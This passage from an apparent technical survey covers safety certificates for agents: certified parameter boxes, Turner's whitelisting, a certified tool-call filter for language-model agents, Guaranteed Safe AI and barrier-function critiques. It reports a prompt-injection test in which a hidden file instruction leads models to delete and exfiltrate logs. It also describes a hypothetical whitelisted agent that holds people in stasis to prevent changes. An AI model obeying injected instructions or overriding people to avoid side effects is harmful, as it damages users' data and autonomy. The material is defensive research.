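The agent can now learn the new task with an ordinary algorithm. After each update, the program moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value. For example, if an update raises the weight mentioned above to 1.1, the program lowers it to 0.9. The agent needs no shield on the old task because every policy it can learn is already certified for that task.

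Anisimov and colleagues tested this in two small grid worlds, with ten training runs each. In *Frozen Lake*, the agent has to cross a lake without falling into a hole, and the new task has holes in different places. All the agents learned to cross the new lake, but they behaved very differently when they went back to the old one:

| Training on the new lake | Dangerous states on the old lake with a safe choice | Runs without a fall on the old lake |
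|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% |
| EWC, which penalises changes to important parameters | 94% | 60% |
| Certified box | 100% | 100% |

An agent that chose safely in 88% of the dangerous states still fell in nine out of ten runs, because a single bad choice on its usual route is enough to make it fall.

In the other world, the agent collects apples and has to avoid poisoned ones. None of the agents took a poisoned apple on the old task, although those trained with the two comparison methods would have done so from some states they did not happen to visit. The agents with the certified box did as well on the new task as the unrestricted ones. On larger frozen lakes they also stayed safe on the old task, but on an 8 by 8 grid they did slightly worse on the new one.

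The guarantee covers only the old task, so the agent can still fall into the new lake's holes. It also applies only when the agent always takes the action it ranks highest, but during training the agent also tries others at random. The box may contain no policy that is good at the new task, and it tends to be smaller for deeper networks because the ranges widen with each layer.

The method also needs a finite list of states, each with at least one safe action. The corridor with the stairwell does not meet this condition, because at position 5 the robot slides into the stairwell whatever it does. The rule checks only one step ahead, so it would label going forward from 4 to 5 as safe. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield instead. The deletion algorithm would already have removed position 5, so the shield would label the step from 4 to 5 unsafe.

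## Permitted changes and certified tool use for software agents

An engineer can write down the complete state of a pendulum or a frozen-lake grid world, but not of a household robot or a program that answers email, because too many facts about their surroundings might matter. A designer who wants a whitelist for such an agent must first choose a vocabulary, meaning the facts that the list can refer to. Even a very strict list cannot rule out harms that fall outside this vocabulary.

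### A whitelist of changes

A robot that earns a reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but cannot anticipate every other kind of damage. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), therefore proposed listing the changes an agent may make to objects and penalising all others.

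The agent divides its surroundings into objects and estimates the probability that each object belongs to each of several classes, such as "vase" or "shards". Suppose it gives an object a 95% probability of being a vase and 5% of being shards, and after a collision these become 10% and 90%. The penalty is then 0.85, the probability that moved from "vase" to "shards", times a weight that the designer chooses. The penalty is zero if the change is on a list of permitted changes. A change can be listed in one direction only, so that mending a vase carries no penalty but breaking one does. The agent learns the list from examples of acceptable behaviour.

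The agent then maximises a reduced reward,

$$\bar R(x,u,x') = R(x,u,x') - \text{Penalty}(x,x'),$$

where $x'$ is the state that follows action $u$ in state $x$.

This whitelist contains changes rather than states, and the method involves no certification. It penalises changes outside the list but does not forbid them, so the agent breaks the vase if the reward for a shortcut through it exceeds the penalty. The list also doesn't identify situations in which the agent can no longer avoid a penalised change. A robot that carries a tray of glasses towards a wall at full speed has not changed any object yet, just as a vehicle that can no longer brake in time has not broken any rule yet. Turner expects an agent with some foresight to learn to avoid such situations, but the method does not prevent accidents during learning.

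Turner compared two agents in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. Both earned a reward for reaching a goal square quickly, and neither received an explicit penalty for breaking objects. One used ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and the other added the whitelist. Simulated noise made the agents' recognition of objects slightly unreliable. At reasonable noise levels, the agent with the whitelist finished every level without a side effect, while the ordinary learner broke more than 80 vases.

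The result shows that the penalty works when the designer has already supplied suitable classes, but finding those classes is most of the problem in a real house. The method assumes that the world divides into discrete objects at one level of detail, so that the agent need not track a forest, its trees and their bark at once. It also assumes that the classes describe nearly all harmful side effects, at least indirectly. Pollution, for example, may change no object at first but eventually kill fish. Finally, the method assumes that the classes stay the same.

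### Harms the classes do not describe

Turner claims that gaps in a whitelist limit what the agent can do without making it less safe, which is the usual advantage of whitelists. This holds only for changes from one object class to another. If a robot passes a strong magnet over a hard drive, the object is still a hard drive, so the agent receives no penalty for destroying the data.

The same thing can happen when the agent revises its classes. Suppose breaking up a tiled floor carries a penalty. If the agent starts to see the floor as separate tiles, it can remove them one by one without breaking any object it recognises. Turner sees no easy way to prove that a whitelist keeps its meaning through such a revision.

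An agent can also exploit the way the method handles noise. The method reduces the penalty when a change in belief might be a sensor error, so very slow damage can look like noise and incur almost no penalty.

The most serious problem that Turner admits is *clinginess*. The penalty depends on what happens to the objects, no matter who causes it, so the agent has a reason to stop people from changing things. It might put every fragile object in protective storage before starting work. In one of Turner's examples, an agent cures people of cancer and then keeps them in stasis, because healthy people go on to break things. One commenter called this the most damning flaw, because a safeguard should not make a well-behaved agent worse.

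A partial remedy is to penalise only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. This still penalises changes that people make because of the agent, such as an owner rearranging the furniture to make room for a robot, so the robot still has a reason to interfere.

Another commenter doubted that an agent could learn a sufficiently general list from examples. Ten colours of tile allow 90 changes from one colour to another, and a few demonstrations of painting will not include them all, so the agent has to generalise. But if it learns from a few painted tiles that any colour may become any other, it might apply the same rule to traffic lights, where permission to turn red into green shouldn't imply permission to turn green into red.

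Turner agreed that such reasonable generalisation seemed unlikely and would accept an agent that leaves some tiles unpainted. One possible improvement is to replace the classes with a learned latent space, like the one in which Wilcox and colleagues' surgical robot plans. The penalty is then the distance from a change to the nearest permitted one, so a new colour of paint incurs a small penalty instead of the full one. This makes the list less rigid, but safety then depends on whether the learned distances match what people care about.

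Three months after the whitelisting post, Turner published *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which led to *attainable utility preservation*. This method penalises changes in how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals. By 2019, Turner was arguing that the state of the world is the wrong basis for measuring impact.

### Reducing a transcript to four facts

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) use a much smaller vocabulary and do certify part of the system, a safety filter between the agent's language model and its tools. They study software agents that run on a large language model and act through *tool calls*, such as reading a file, deleting a database or sending a payment. Some of these calls are irreversible. They certify the filter rather than the model because the model is too complicated to analyse and its developer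 may replace it within months.

Everything that the agent has read and done makes up its transcript, which can grow without limit. An engineer replaces it with a few yes-or-no questions, called *predicates*, and the answers form the *abstract state*. In the file-system test, the predicates are:

- Is the agent in the protected directory, which holds the production files?
- Does it have permission to write?
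- Has it received confirmation for the change?
- Has it already issued a destructive call?

Four answers give 16 combinations. The agent can read, write, delete, send, change permissions or halt, so the filter needs a decision for each of the $16 \times 6 = 96$ pairs of state and action.

The *halt* action ends the task and hands control to a human. A software agent can usually stop, unlike a drone in mid-air. The filter permits halting in every state, so the agent always has a permitted action. A filter that permits only halting has a certified risk of zero. But Baheri and Wei assume that halting is safe, which isn't true of every task. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's database may leave the hospital without its patient records.

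### Bounding the risk from ordinary logs

The filter uses a list of the possible next states for every pair of state and action. The engineer writes this list and estimates the probability of each next state from logs of past tasks. Listing too many next states only makes the filter more restrictive, but omitting one that can occur breaks the guarantee.

Logs of a working agent are hard to use as evidence because the agent chooses its actions in response to earlier results. For example, if it stops using a tool after the first failure, the number of records depends on what they contain. Baheri and Wei fix a number $n_0$ for each pair before they look at the logs and use only the first $n_0$ records. If a pair has fewer than $n_0$ records, they allow any probabilities for its listed results.

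For the other pairs, the true probabilities may differ from the estimates by a total of at most

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\delta}},$$

where $k$ is the number of possible next states, $R$ the number of pairs and $\delta$ the accepted chance that any of these bounds is wrong. A computer then works out the highest risk that remains plausible. Let $\bar V_k(x)$ be the bound on the probability of harm within $k$ further calls from state $x$. It is 1 if harm has already occurred and 0 after a halt. For other states, $\bar V_0 = 0$ and

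$$\bar V_k(x) = \max_{u \text{ permitted}} \;\; \max_{q \in C(x,u)} \;\; \sum_{x'} q(x')\,\bar V_{k-1}(x'),$$

where $C(x,u)$ contains all the probabilities that the logs do not rule out. The calculation therefore assumes both the most harmful permitted action and the most harmful plausible probabilities.

The result is a bound on risk for each abstract state. States whose bound is at most the accepted risk $\varepsilon$ could serve as a certified set, but Baheri and Wei require only the starting state to meet this limit. The agent may therefore enter a riskier state later, as long as the total probability of harm stays within $\varepsilon$.

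To build the filter, a program starts by permitting every action, then forbids one at a time until the starting state meets the limit. It gives priority to forbidding actions that carry a lot of risk and that an agent pursuing the task rarely needs, and it tries to keep the goal reachable. The program can use the same logs to choose the filter and to certify it, because the error bound covers all the probabilities at once, whichever actions the filter permits. Hashimoto and colleagues needed fresh data for each new set because their bound covered only a set fixed in advance.

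With confidence $1-\delta$, the bound holds for every controller that takes only permitted actions, including one optimized to cause harm. A company can therefore install a new language model without calculating a new certificate, as long as the tools, their permissions and the definition of harm stay the same.

Certifying a low risk from logs takes a lot of data. Suppose a call has two possible results, one of them harmful, and it went well all 4,000 times in the logs. With 96 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is about 0.064. Half of $\beta$ could move to the harmful result, so the true probability of harm could still be 3.2% per call. If the agent can make the call ten times, the bound on harm is about 28%. To bring that bound down to 5%, the engineer would need about 158,000 harmless records.

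### Testing the filter

Baheri and Wei first used a grid of 7 by 7 squares with a forbidden block in the middle, where they knew the true probabilities. A filter built from 12,000 logged episodes had a certified risk of 7.2% and an actual worst-case risk of 0.9%. They then drew 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes and built a filter from each set. The true risk was at or below the certified risk every time. The first filter was so cautious that it forbade half of all pairs. It would have forbidden only a quarter if it could also have used the discarded records.

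In the file-system test, the agent has to obtain confirmation and then make an authorised change to the production files. It can cause harm in two ways: by giving itself access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never did either. Five filters built from these logs gave very different protection:

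| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with a hostile controller | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs with fewer than ten records | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The filter that relied on the estimates assigned zero probability to harms that had not been observed, so it permitted the calls that caused them. Baheri and Wei's filter treated missing evidence as a possible danger and needed to forbid only four of the 96 pairs.

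With 4,000 records per pair, permitting a call that could lead directly to harm would add at least three percentage points to the risk bound of its state. A certified risk of zero must therefore come almost entirely from the engineer's lists of possible next states, on which the remaining calls have no dangerous results. If the engineer had left the harmful results off those lists, the filter would have permitted the same calls as the filters that failed.

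Baheri and Wei then put language models behind the same filter without recalculating it. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models with downloadable weights, each with and without randomness in its answers. With the scripted agent, this made seven controllers, which ran 150 episodes each. In 39 of the 150, the first file that the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the filter blocked a call, the model could try again, and the fourth refusal in a row ended the task. The table shows the models without randomness:

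| Controller | Harm: no filter | Harm: filter | Success: no filter | Success: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the seven caused harm in any of the 1,050 filtered episodes. The largest model was harmful only when attacked, and 31 of the 39 attacks succeeded without the filter, but none succeeded with it. The filter also helped the middle model, which tended to change its permissions before it had confirmation. When the filter refused, the model went back and obtained the confirmation. The smallest model kept proposing the same forbidden call until the filter ended the task.

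These models are weak by the standards of late 2026. This matters less than it would in an ordinary test, since the theorem applies to any controller. But the theorem covers only harms that the predicates describe, and a more capable agent is more likely to find others. Baheri and Wei also designed the sandbox themselves, so the predicates cover its possible harms better than they would cover those in a company's real file system.

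### Whether the predicates capture enough

The certificate assumes that the abstract state and the action contain everything in the transcript that affects the probabilities of the next abstract state. If a predicate records that the agent has confirmation but not what the confirmation was for, an agent with permission to rename a file is in the same state as one with permission to overwrite the customer database, and the filter treats them alike. Similarly, if every "write" counts as the same action, the filter can't distinguish correcting a spelling from writing a script that deletes the directory.

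Baheri and Wei test the assumption by checking whether the previous abstract state helps predict the next one when the current state and action are known. If it does, the predicates omit relevant information. They found no such effect in any of the 160 pairs with enough data on the grid, or in any of 15 in the file system. When they removed the confirmation predicate, they detected the effect in four of seven pairs.

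The test can reveal that a set of predicates is inadequate, but passing it doesn't prove the set adequate, because the test covers only actions in the logs and looks back only one step. If an engineer adds predicates in response to the test, the certificate needs separate data, because the original logs have influenced the choice of states.

The theory can allow for slightly incomplete predicates. If the rest of the transcript changes the next-state probabilities by a total of at most $\eta$, the bound on risk over $T$ calls rises by at most $T\eta/2$. With ten calls, an $\eta$ of only 0.01 adds five percentage points, which is the entire risk limit in the file-system test. The largest difference measured in that test was 0.08, which is well within the range expected from chance, but a real difference of that size would add about 40 points. The logs are therefore not enough to establish that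 the assumption holds closely enough for the certificate, and the engineer has to judge this from knowledge of the system.

Another assumption is that the tools respond the same way to every controller. A file system deletes a file no matter which model issues the command, but a person may respond differently to different models. In the sandbox, each request to read has a 50% chance of producing confirmation. If a human gave the confirmation instead, a persuasive model might get it far more often than the scripted agent that produced the logs.

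### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to provide certificates of this general kind for much more powerful systems. They argue that testing can uncover dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out, and that AI in critical roles should meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Their proposal has three components:

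- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what the modellers do not know.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Every certificate in the earlier cases has these components. For the braking vehicle, the world model is the equation of motion, the specification is to stay in front of the wall, and the proof is a few lines of algebra. In Baheri and Wei's filter, the world model is the set of possible next states and their probabilities, and the risk calculation acts as the verifier.

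Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety they would provide. World models range from no model at all, through learned simulators that nobody can interpret, to models that experts have audited or derived from the laws of physics. The highest-ranked specification is a complete description of everything people might want in any situation. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for a person to read.

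An uncertain world model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend handling parts of the world that are hard to predict, such as human behaviour, by listing everything that might happen and proving safety for all of it. This is equivalent to assuming a bounded disturbance in control theory. In both cases, allowing for too many possibilities may leave the system with no action that it can prove safe.

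### Doubts about specifying what is acceptable

Writing a specification for a robot arm is routine, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder for general-purpose systems. Their example is a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The specification could instead forbid only advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary cases but fail once a powerful system optimises for it.

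Critics argue that there is no workable middle ground between a loose specification, which misses important harms, and a strict one, which makes the system do nothing or hold the world on whatever path looks least harmful. They ask, for instance, what formula would let an AI change someone's mind through good arguments but prevent it from driving that person insane. They think finding an adequate formula would be about as hard as giving the AI the right values.

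Supporters concede that the most likely failure is a paralysed system, but reply that many valuable jobs don't need a complete account of human values. For example, a robot could install solar panels under a specification that forbids injuring animals or permanently altering existing buildings, and limits its conversation to a fixed script. Supporters do not expect the method to make general-purpose chatbots safe. Critics answer that this leaves out the cases where they most wanted a guarantee. They would also like to see a working demonstration.

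Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. The difficulty is therefore widespread, but the specification is no easier to write. Their suggestion to specify the behaviour of the whole system is more helpful, because engineers can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian even though nobody can define correct recognition of a pedestrian for every possible image. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases in which two candidate specifications conflict.

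Supporters also recommend monitoring the system while it runs, in case the world doesn't match the model. A guarantee that rests on assumptions needs such a monitor, although one critic, who approves of monitoring, argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless. The monitor on Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor kept it from hitting the ground when a fan produced stronger disturbances than the certificate allowed for.

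### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let an autonomous agent act only within agreed limits. The programme would fund a language for models and proofs, train AI systems to use it, and demonstrate the result on a task such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped that a convincing demonstration would help persuade countries to use powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

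ARIA dropped the training part in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme would instead build better tools for those models to use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall, which could protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

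Nora Ammann has since become the programme's director. Ammann's current plan, *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 (May 2026), moves the £18 million intended for training to the tools. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's undated web page *Funded projects*, the total budget is £59 million and ARIA accepts applications for cybersecurity projects on a rolling basis. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

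Software is a more promising place to start than the physical world, because programmers have defined exactly what most of its instructions do. An earlier American military research programme, HACMS, showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. However, the proofs took a lot of human work, which grew quickly with the size of the program. Ammann expects AI to write most of these proofs in future and a small trusted program to check them.

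Mistakes in the specifications and assumptions would then become the main danger, since a proof checker can't check whether people have specified the right thing. The programme therefore funds ways to help people examine specifications, for example by showing them unexpected cases that a specification permits. It also supports research on how the people affected by a system can help decide which risks are acceptable.

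## What the certificates assume and how they fail

Every certificate in the eight cases guarantees that the system can meet its deployment objective from a certified state, provided certain assumptions hold. The table compares these guarantees with what the designers had to know to obtain them.

| Case | Deployment objective | How engineers build the set | What certifies a state | What the designer must know | Guarantee |
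|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking vehicle | Never hit the wall | By formula, or by working backwards from the failures | A stopping distance no longer than the gap | Braking limit, disturbance bound | Proved for the model |
| Aircraft encounters | No near mid-air collision | By formula, with a computer-checked proof | Every compliant response misses the intruder | Limits on the pilot's delay and acceleration, how the intruder can move | Proved for the model |
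| F-16 | Stay clear of the ground | By simulating a fixed recovery from the current state | A predicted path that clears the terrain | Aircraft dynamics, terrain map | Empirical: test flights and service record |
| Finite worlds | Never enter a failure state | By deleting states with no safe action | An action that is sure to lead to another certified state | Every possible result of every action | Proved, or probabilistic if the shield tolerates some risk |
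| Racing car, cable robot | Finish the task | By collecting states from successful runs | A recorded success, or a classifier's estimate | One successful run, a model for planning | Proved for exact models, empirical on the machines |
| Inverted pendulum | Return to upright | By growing a small certified region | A Lyapunov function that falls under every plausible prediction | An initial safe set, limits on how fast the dynamics vary | Probabilistic in theory, empirical with the error band used |
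| Spacecraft docking | Dock without breaking the speed limit | By training against a verifier's counterexamples | The value of a verified neural network | Exact equations of motion | Proved for the model |
| Software agents | Avoid listed harms | From logs and lists of possible results | An upper bound on the risk of harm | The relevant facts, every possible result of a tool call | Probabilistic |

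A proof about a model covers the real machine only if four assumptions hold, and all the cases share them in some form. The model and its disturbance bound must be right, the controller must receive the correct state, the machine must be able to carry out the actions the proof relies on, and the objective must stay the same.

### The model and its disturbance bound

A vehicle deep inside its certified set can usually stay safe in a stronger gust than its designer allowed for. At the boundary it has no such margin, because the proof already assumes the vehicle brakes as hard as it can. A wrong model is therefore more dangerous for a policy that gets more reward by operating close to the boundary, like the racing car's, than for one that stays farther inside.

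Learning the model from data reduces the error but requires other assumptions, which Schoellig and colleagues list for each family of methods. Linear regression requires the user to specify which terms the equations of motion may contain. A Gaussian process requires a noise model and a *kernel*, a function describing how similar the dynamics are at neighbouring states. Model-free reinforcement learning requires little more than a reward and a definition of the states and actions, but it has no built-in guarantee.

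If the model has the wrong terms, more data makes the estimate more precise but not correct. Suppose the drag on a drone grows with the square of its speed, but the engineer's model includes only drag proportional to speed. Flights at 10 m/s then give a precise coefficient, but at 20 m/s the true drag is twice what the model predicts.

The usual safeguard is a runtime monitor, like the one that kept Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor away from the fan. A monitor can detect a disturbance only once it has begun to affect the machine, so the machine must still have enough margin to respond.

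### Errors and gaps in the measured state

Suppose the braking vehicle's sensors can be wrong by up to 0.5 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed. When they measure 10 m/s, the vehicle may be moving at 10.5 m/s and need about 11 m to stop. The wall may also be 0.5 m closer than measured, so the filter must brake fully at a measured distance of about 11.5 m instead of 10 m.

According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), most barrier functions designed for robustness still assume that the controller has the true state. *Measurement-robust* barrier functions add a margin for sensor error, but they need a known bound on that error. The error may also change over time, as in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), where a vehicle's position estimate drifts between satellite fixes. A margin that is large enough just after a fix may be too small just before the next one. With learned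 perception, an unfamiliar scene can produce a larger error than any in the test data, a problem that *ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses. A margin for sensor error may also require more braking than the machine can produce, so *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) treats estimation error and actuator limits together.

A margin does not help if the state lacks a relevant variable. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Matthew Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The main policy left the pan there, so the safety filter had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. A filter with colour and infrared cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter with only the colour camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20 trials. Its learned safe policy usually left the pan on the hotplate even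 after the filter had intervened.

The researchers then trained a third filter, which also used only colour images in operation, but its world model had to predict the infrared images too during training. This filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It intervened earlier and at more varied temperatures than the filter with both cameras, because colour images still contain little information about heat.

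In another test, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty, and was not allowed to spill any rice. Kim and colleagues compared a filter that used a camera and a touch sensor with one that used only the camera, and adjusted both so that each should miss about 12% of spills. With a full bottle, both let the robot spill in 14% of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, pouring is harmless, and the filter with both sensors allowed it in 60% of trials, compared with 18% for the camera-only filter. The camera-only filter could not distinguish a full bottle from an empty one, so it could meet the target only by blocking most pours.

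### Whether a safe action exists

The standard theorem about barrier functions assumes that the barrier function $h$ is valid, meaning that every state in the set has a physically possible action that satisfies the barrier inequality. Under that assumption, a sufficiently smooth controller that always satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the set. Kim accepts the theorem but argues that many papers choose $h$ from the shape of the obstacles, cite the theorem and claim a guarantee without ever checking that $h$ is valid.

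Kim illustrates the pattern with a deliberately empty theorem: if some policy keeps the system safe forever, then the system is safe under that policy. Assuming that $h$ is a barrier function means assuming that a safe action exists everywhere in the set, which is the hard part of the proof. Kim therefore calls $h$ a *candidate* until someone has verified the inequality with the machine's real limits. For the braking vehicle, the distance to the wall failed this check and the spare distance passed.

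If a candidate fails, the engineer can change $h$, lower the gain or restrict the claim to a smaller region, for instance by capping speed. The machine's dynamics and actuator limits are fixed. The inequality is easy to satisfy on paper if the engineer wrongly assumes that the motors have unlimited force.

Kim also lists weaker kinds of evidence that authors mistake for a guarantee. A penalty for unsafe behaviour leaves the unsafe actions available, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. A hard constraint in an optimisation problem gives no protection once the problem has no solution. Successful trials do not prove invariance either, and Kim remarks that even a million successes could precede a failure. A million independent successes would still be strong evidence that failures are rarer than about three in a million under the same conditions. Most demonstrations have ten to a hundred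 trials, and a perfect record over a hundred is compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

### Systems that are safe when left alone

Some demonstrations are uninformative because the system would stay safe without any control. Kim calls a system *passively safe* if it stays in the safe set when the control input is zero. The simulated robot without inertia is passively safe among fixed obstacles, and it never collided even under Kim's naive rule. A robot arm is also passively safe if the model assumes that its joints follow velocity commands perfectly, and Kim's simulated three-joint arm never collided either. Kim objects to papers that state a theorem for general machines and then demonstrate it only on such models.

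For the robot with inertia, the collision rate depended on the speed cap as well as the gain. At a gain of 3, it had no collisions when its speed was capped at 1 m/s, but it collided in 30% to 33% of trials when the cap was 2 m/s or more. The same certificate would have looked perfect in a demonstration at low speed. At every setting, the optimisation problem became unsolvable in 8% of trials or fewer, so most of the crashes happened without that warning.

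When obstacles move, even a robot without inertia loses passive safety. If a person walks towards it at 1.5 m/s, the gap shrinks while the robot stands still. The certificate then holds only if the person's speed is limited and the robot can get out of the way.

### Removing the filter after training

Kim's last experiment tests whether a robot can learn safety from a barrier function and then do without the filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, propose this approach for humanoid robots, which have limited onboard computing power and noisy state estimates. They filter the robot's actions during training and also reward it for satisfying the barrier condition. The trained policy let a real Unitree G1 humanoid avoid obstacles and climb stairs with no filter. Their theorem doesn't cover this unfiltered policy, only the filtered motion during training, in a simplified model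 where the robot moves exactly as commanded.

Kim trained two policies to steer a simulated robot through a moving crowd. One had an ordinary reward, and the other had an additional reward based on a barrier function. Kim then ran each with and without a filter, using 500 episodes per condition. With 20 moving obstacles, the robot collided in these shares of episodes:

| Training | No filter in operation | Filter in operation |
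|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Added barrier reward | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The filter clearly reduced collisions. The benefit of the added reward is less certain, because a difference of 3.8 percentage points over 500 episodes could be due to chance. The experiment also tests only part of Yang and colleagues' method, since Kim added the reward but did not filter actions during training.

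With the filter on, nearly one episode in ten still ended in a collision. Kim suggests that the constraints from several people can conflict when the robot's speed is limited, and that updating the filter every 0.1 seconds introduces further errors. For example, constraints conflict when a vehicle is between a wall and a truck following close behind, and it may have to brake at 4 m/s² or more to avoid the wall but at 3 m/s² or less to avoid the truck. No action avoids both, even though the vehicle could avoid either one alone.

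### Replies to the critique

Kim recommends that authors state exactly which set they claim is safe, over what range of speeds and positions, and whether the claim holds continuously or only when the controller updates. They should also show that a permitted action exists at every point in that range. Several lines of work try to do this.

With a backup barrier function, a safe action always exists because the backup policy's own action is available, as *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes. Someone still has to certify the small invariant set that the policy returns to, but *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* points out that this is often much easier than checking whether the whole constraint set is invariant. When constraints conflict, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) certifies regions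 where the filter always has a solution, for linear systems in which several constraints act along the same control direction.

Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models*, defend the use of simple models. They treat a drone as a point that moves at the commanded velocity and find a barrier function $h$ for the point. The real drone follows commands with some error, which they measure with a function $V$. They then use the combined barrier

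$$B(x) = h(x) - \frac{1}{\mu}V(x),$$

where $\mu$ is a positive constant. If $h$ is the distance to a wall in metres, $\mu = 2$ and $V = 1$, the drone must stay at least half a metre away. As the tracking error shrinks, it may go closer.

The guarantee carries over to the full drone if $V$ shrinks fast enough compared with the rate at which $h$ may fall. If the tracking error never disappears, or the simple model doesn't match the real motion, the theorem only limits how far the drone can go past the boundary. Cohen and colleagues argue that many machines already have good tracking controllers, and demonstrated the method on a real hopping robot. This answers Kim's objection if someone certifies the tracking controller. Commercial controllers are often black boxes, and assuming that a suitable $V$ exists for one would leave the crucial step unproved.

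### Variables outside the barrier function

Even a valid barrier function protects only the quantity it measures. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, give an example with three variables:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = u, \qquad \dot x_3 = 3x_1 + x_2 + a x_3.$$

The safety rule is $x_1 \ge 0$, which the filter enforces by requiring $u \ge -6x_1 - 5x_2$. Without the filter, a standard controller brings all three variables to their targets, whether $a$ is $-1$ or $1$. With the filter, the system still settles at its target when $a = -1$, but when $a = 1$, $x_3$ grows without limit even though $x_1$ stays non-negative.

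This happens because the filter keeps both $x_1$ and $2x_1 + x_2$ from becoming negative, so their sum, $3x_1 + x_2$, cannot become negative either. With $a = 1$, $x_3$ therefore grows at a rate of at least $x_3$. Once it is positive, it at least doubles every 0.7 seconds, and no action the filter permits can reduce it. In this simulation, the unfiltered controller never broke the safety rule. The filter intervened because $x_1$ was falling too quickly for the barrier condition, and the failure would not have happened without that intervention.

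Control theorists call a system *minimum phase* if its other variables settle by themselves when a controller holds the monitored quantity constant. Choi and colleagues adapt this condition to safety filters, which only have to keep the monitored quantity non-negative. They prove that the whole state can stay bounded if a non-negative control signal can stabilise the other variables and some further conditions hold.

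One of these conditions is a high enough gain. Choi and colleagues simulated a cart carrying a pole, with a filter that kept the pole within 60° of upright. With a naive filter, the pole stayed within the limit but the cart kept drifting away. A controller designed to stabilise the cart's position still let it drift at a gain of 2, but kept it bounded at a gain of 10. In Kim's simulations, however, high gains led to crashes because the robot could not brake hard enough. Choi and colleagues assume unlimited control inputs, and they acknowledge that real limits may make the remaining variables impossible to stabilise.

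A second actuator can help. When the researchers added a motor at the pole's pivot, the filter could keep the pole within its limit and also prevent the cart from drifting. Another solution is to include limits on every variable in the constraint set. A controlled invariant set within those limits cannot contain a path along which $x_3$ grows without bound, although the set may be small or empty.

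### Objectives that change or depend on the past

If the objective changes, a system can fall outside its certified set even though its state has not changed. Suppose the braking vehicle is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s when its software switches to the passenger limit of 3 m/s². It now needs almost 17 m to stop, so it would hit the wall if it kept to the new limit. A safe switch must happen in a state that belongs to both the old and the new set.

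Certificate repair deals with a new obstacle after it appears. *AnySafe* prepares for changes by training one filter for many failure sets. During training, any image from the world model's data can serve as the constraint, and a calibrated similarity measure determines which other states count as failures. The filter has therefore been trained only on constraints from that data.

Other objectives depend on what has already happened, so no set of positions can express them. Adding memory to the state is enough for rules about order, such as the delivery drone's rule to visit both points before it returns.

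A robot that has to patrol between A and B forever can store which point comes next, but it also needs a quantity, such as the distance to that point, that decreases until the robot arrives and then resets. Logicians express such rules about repetition with a *Büchi automaton*, a small machine that checks whether certain events keep recurring.

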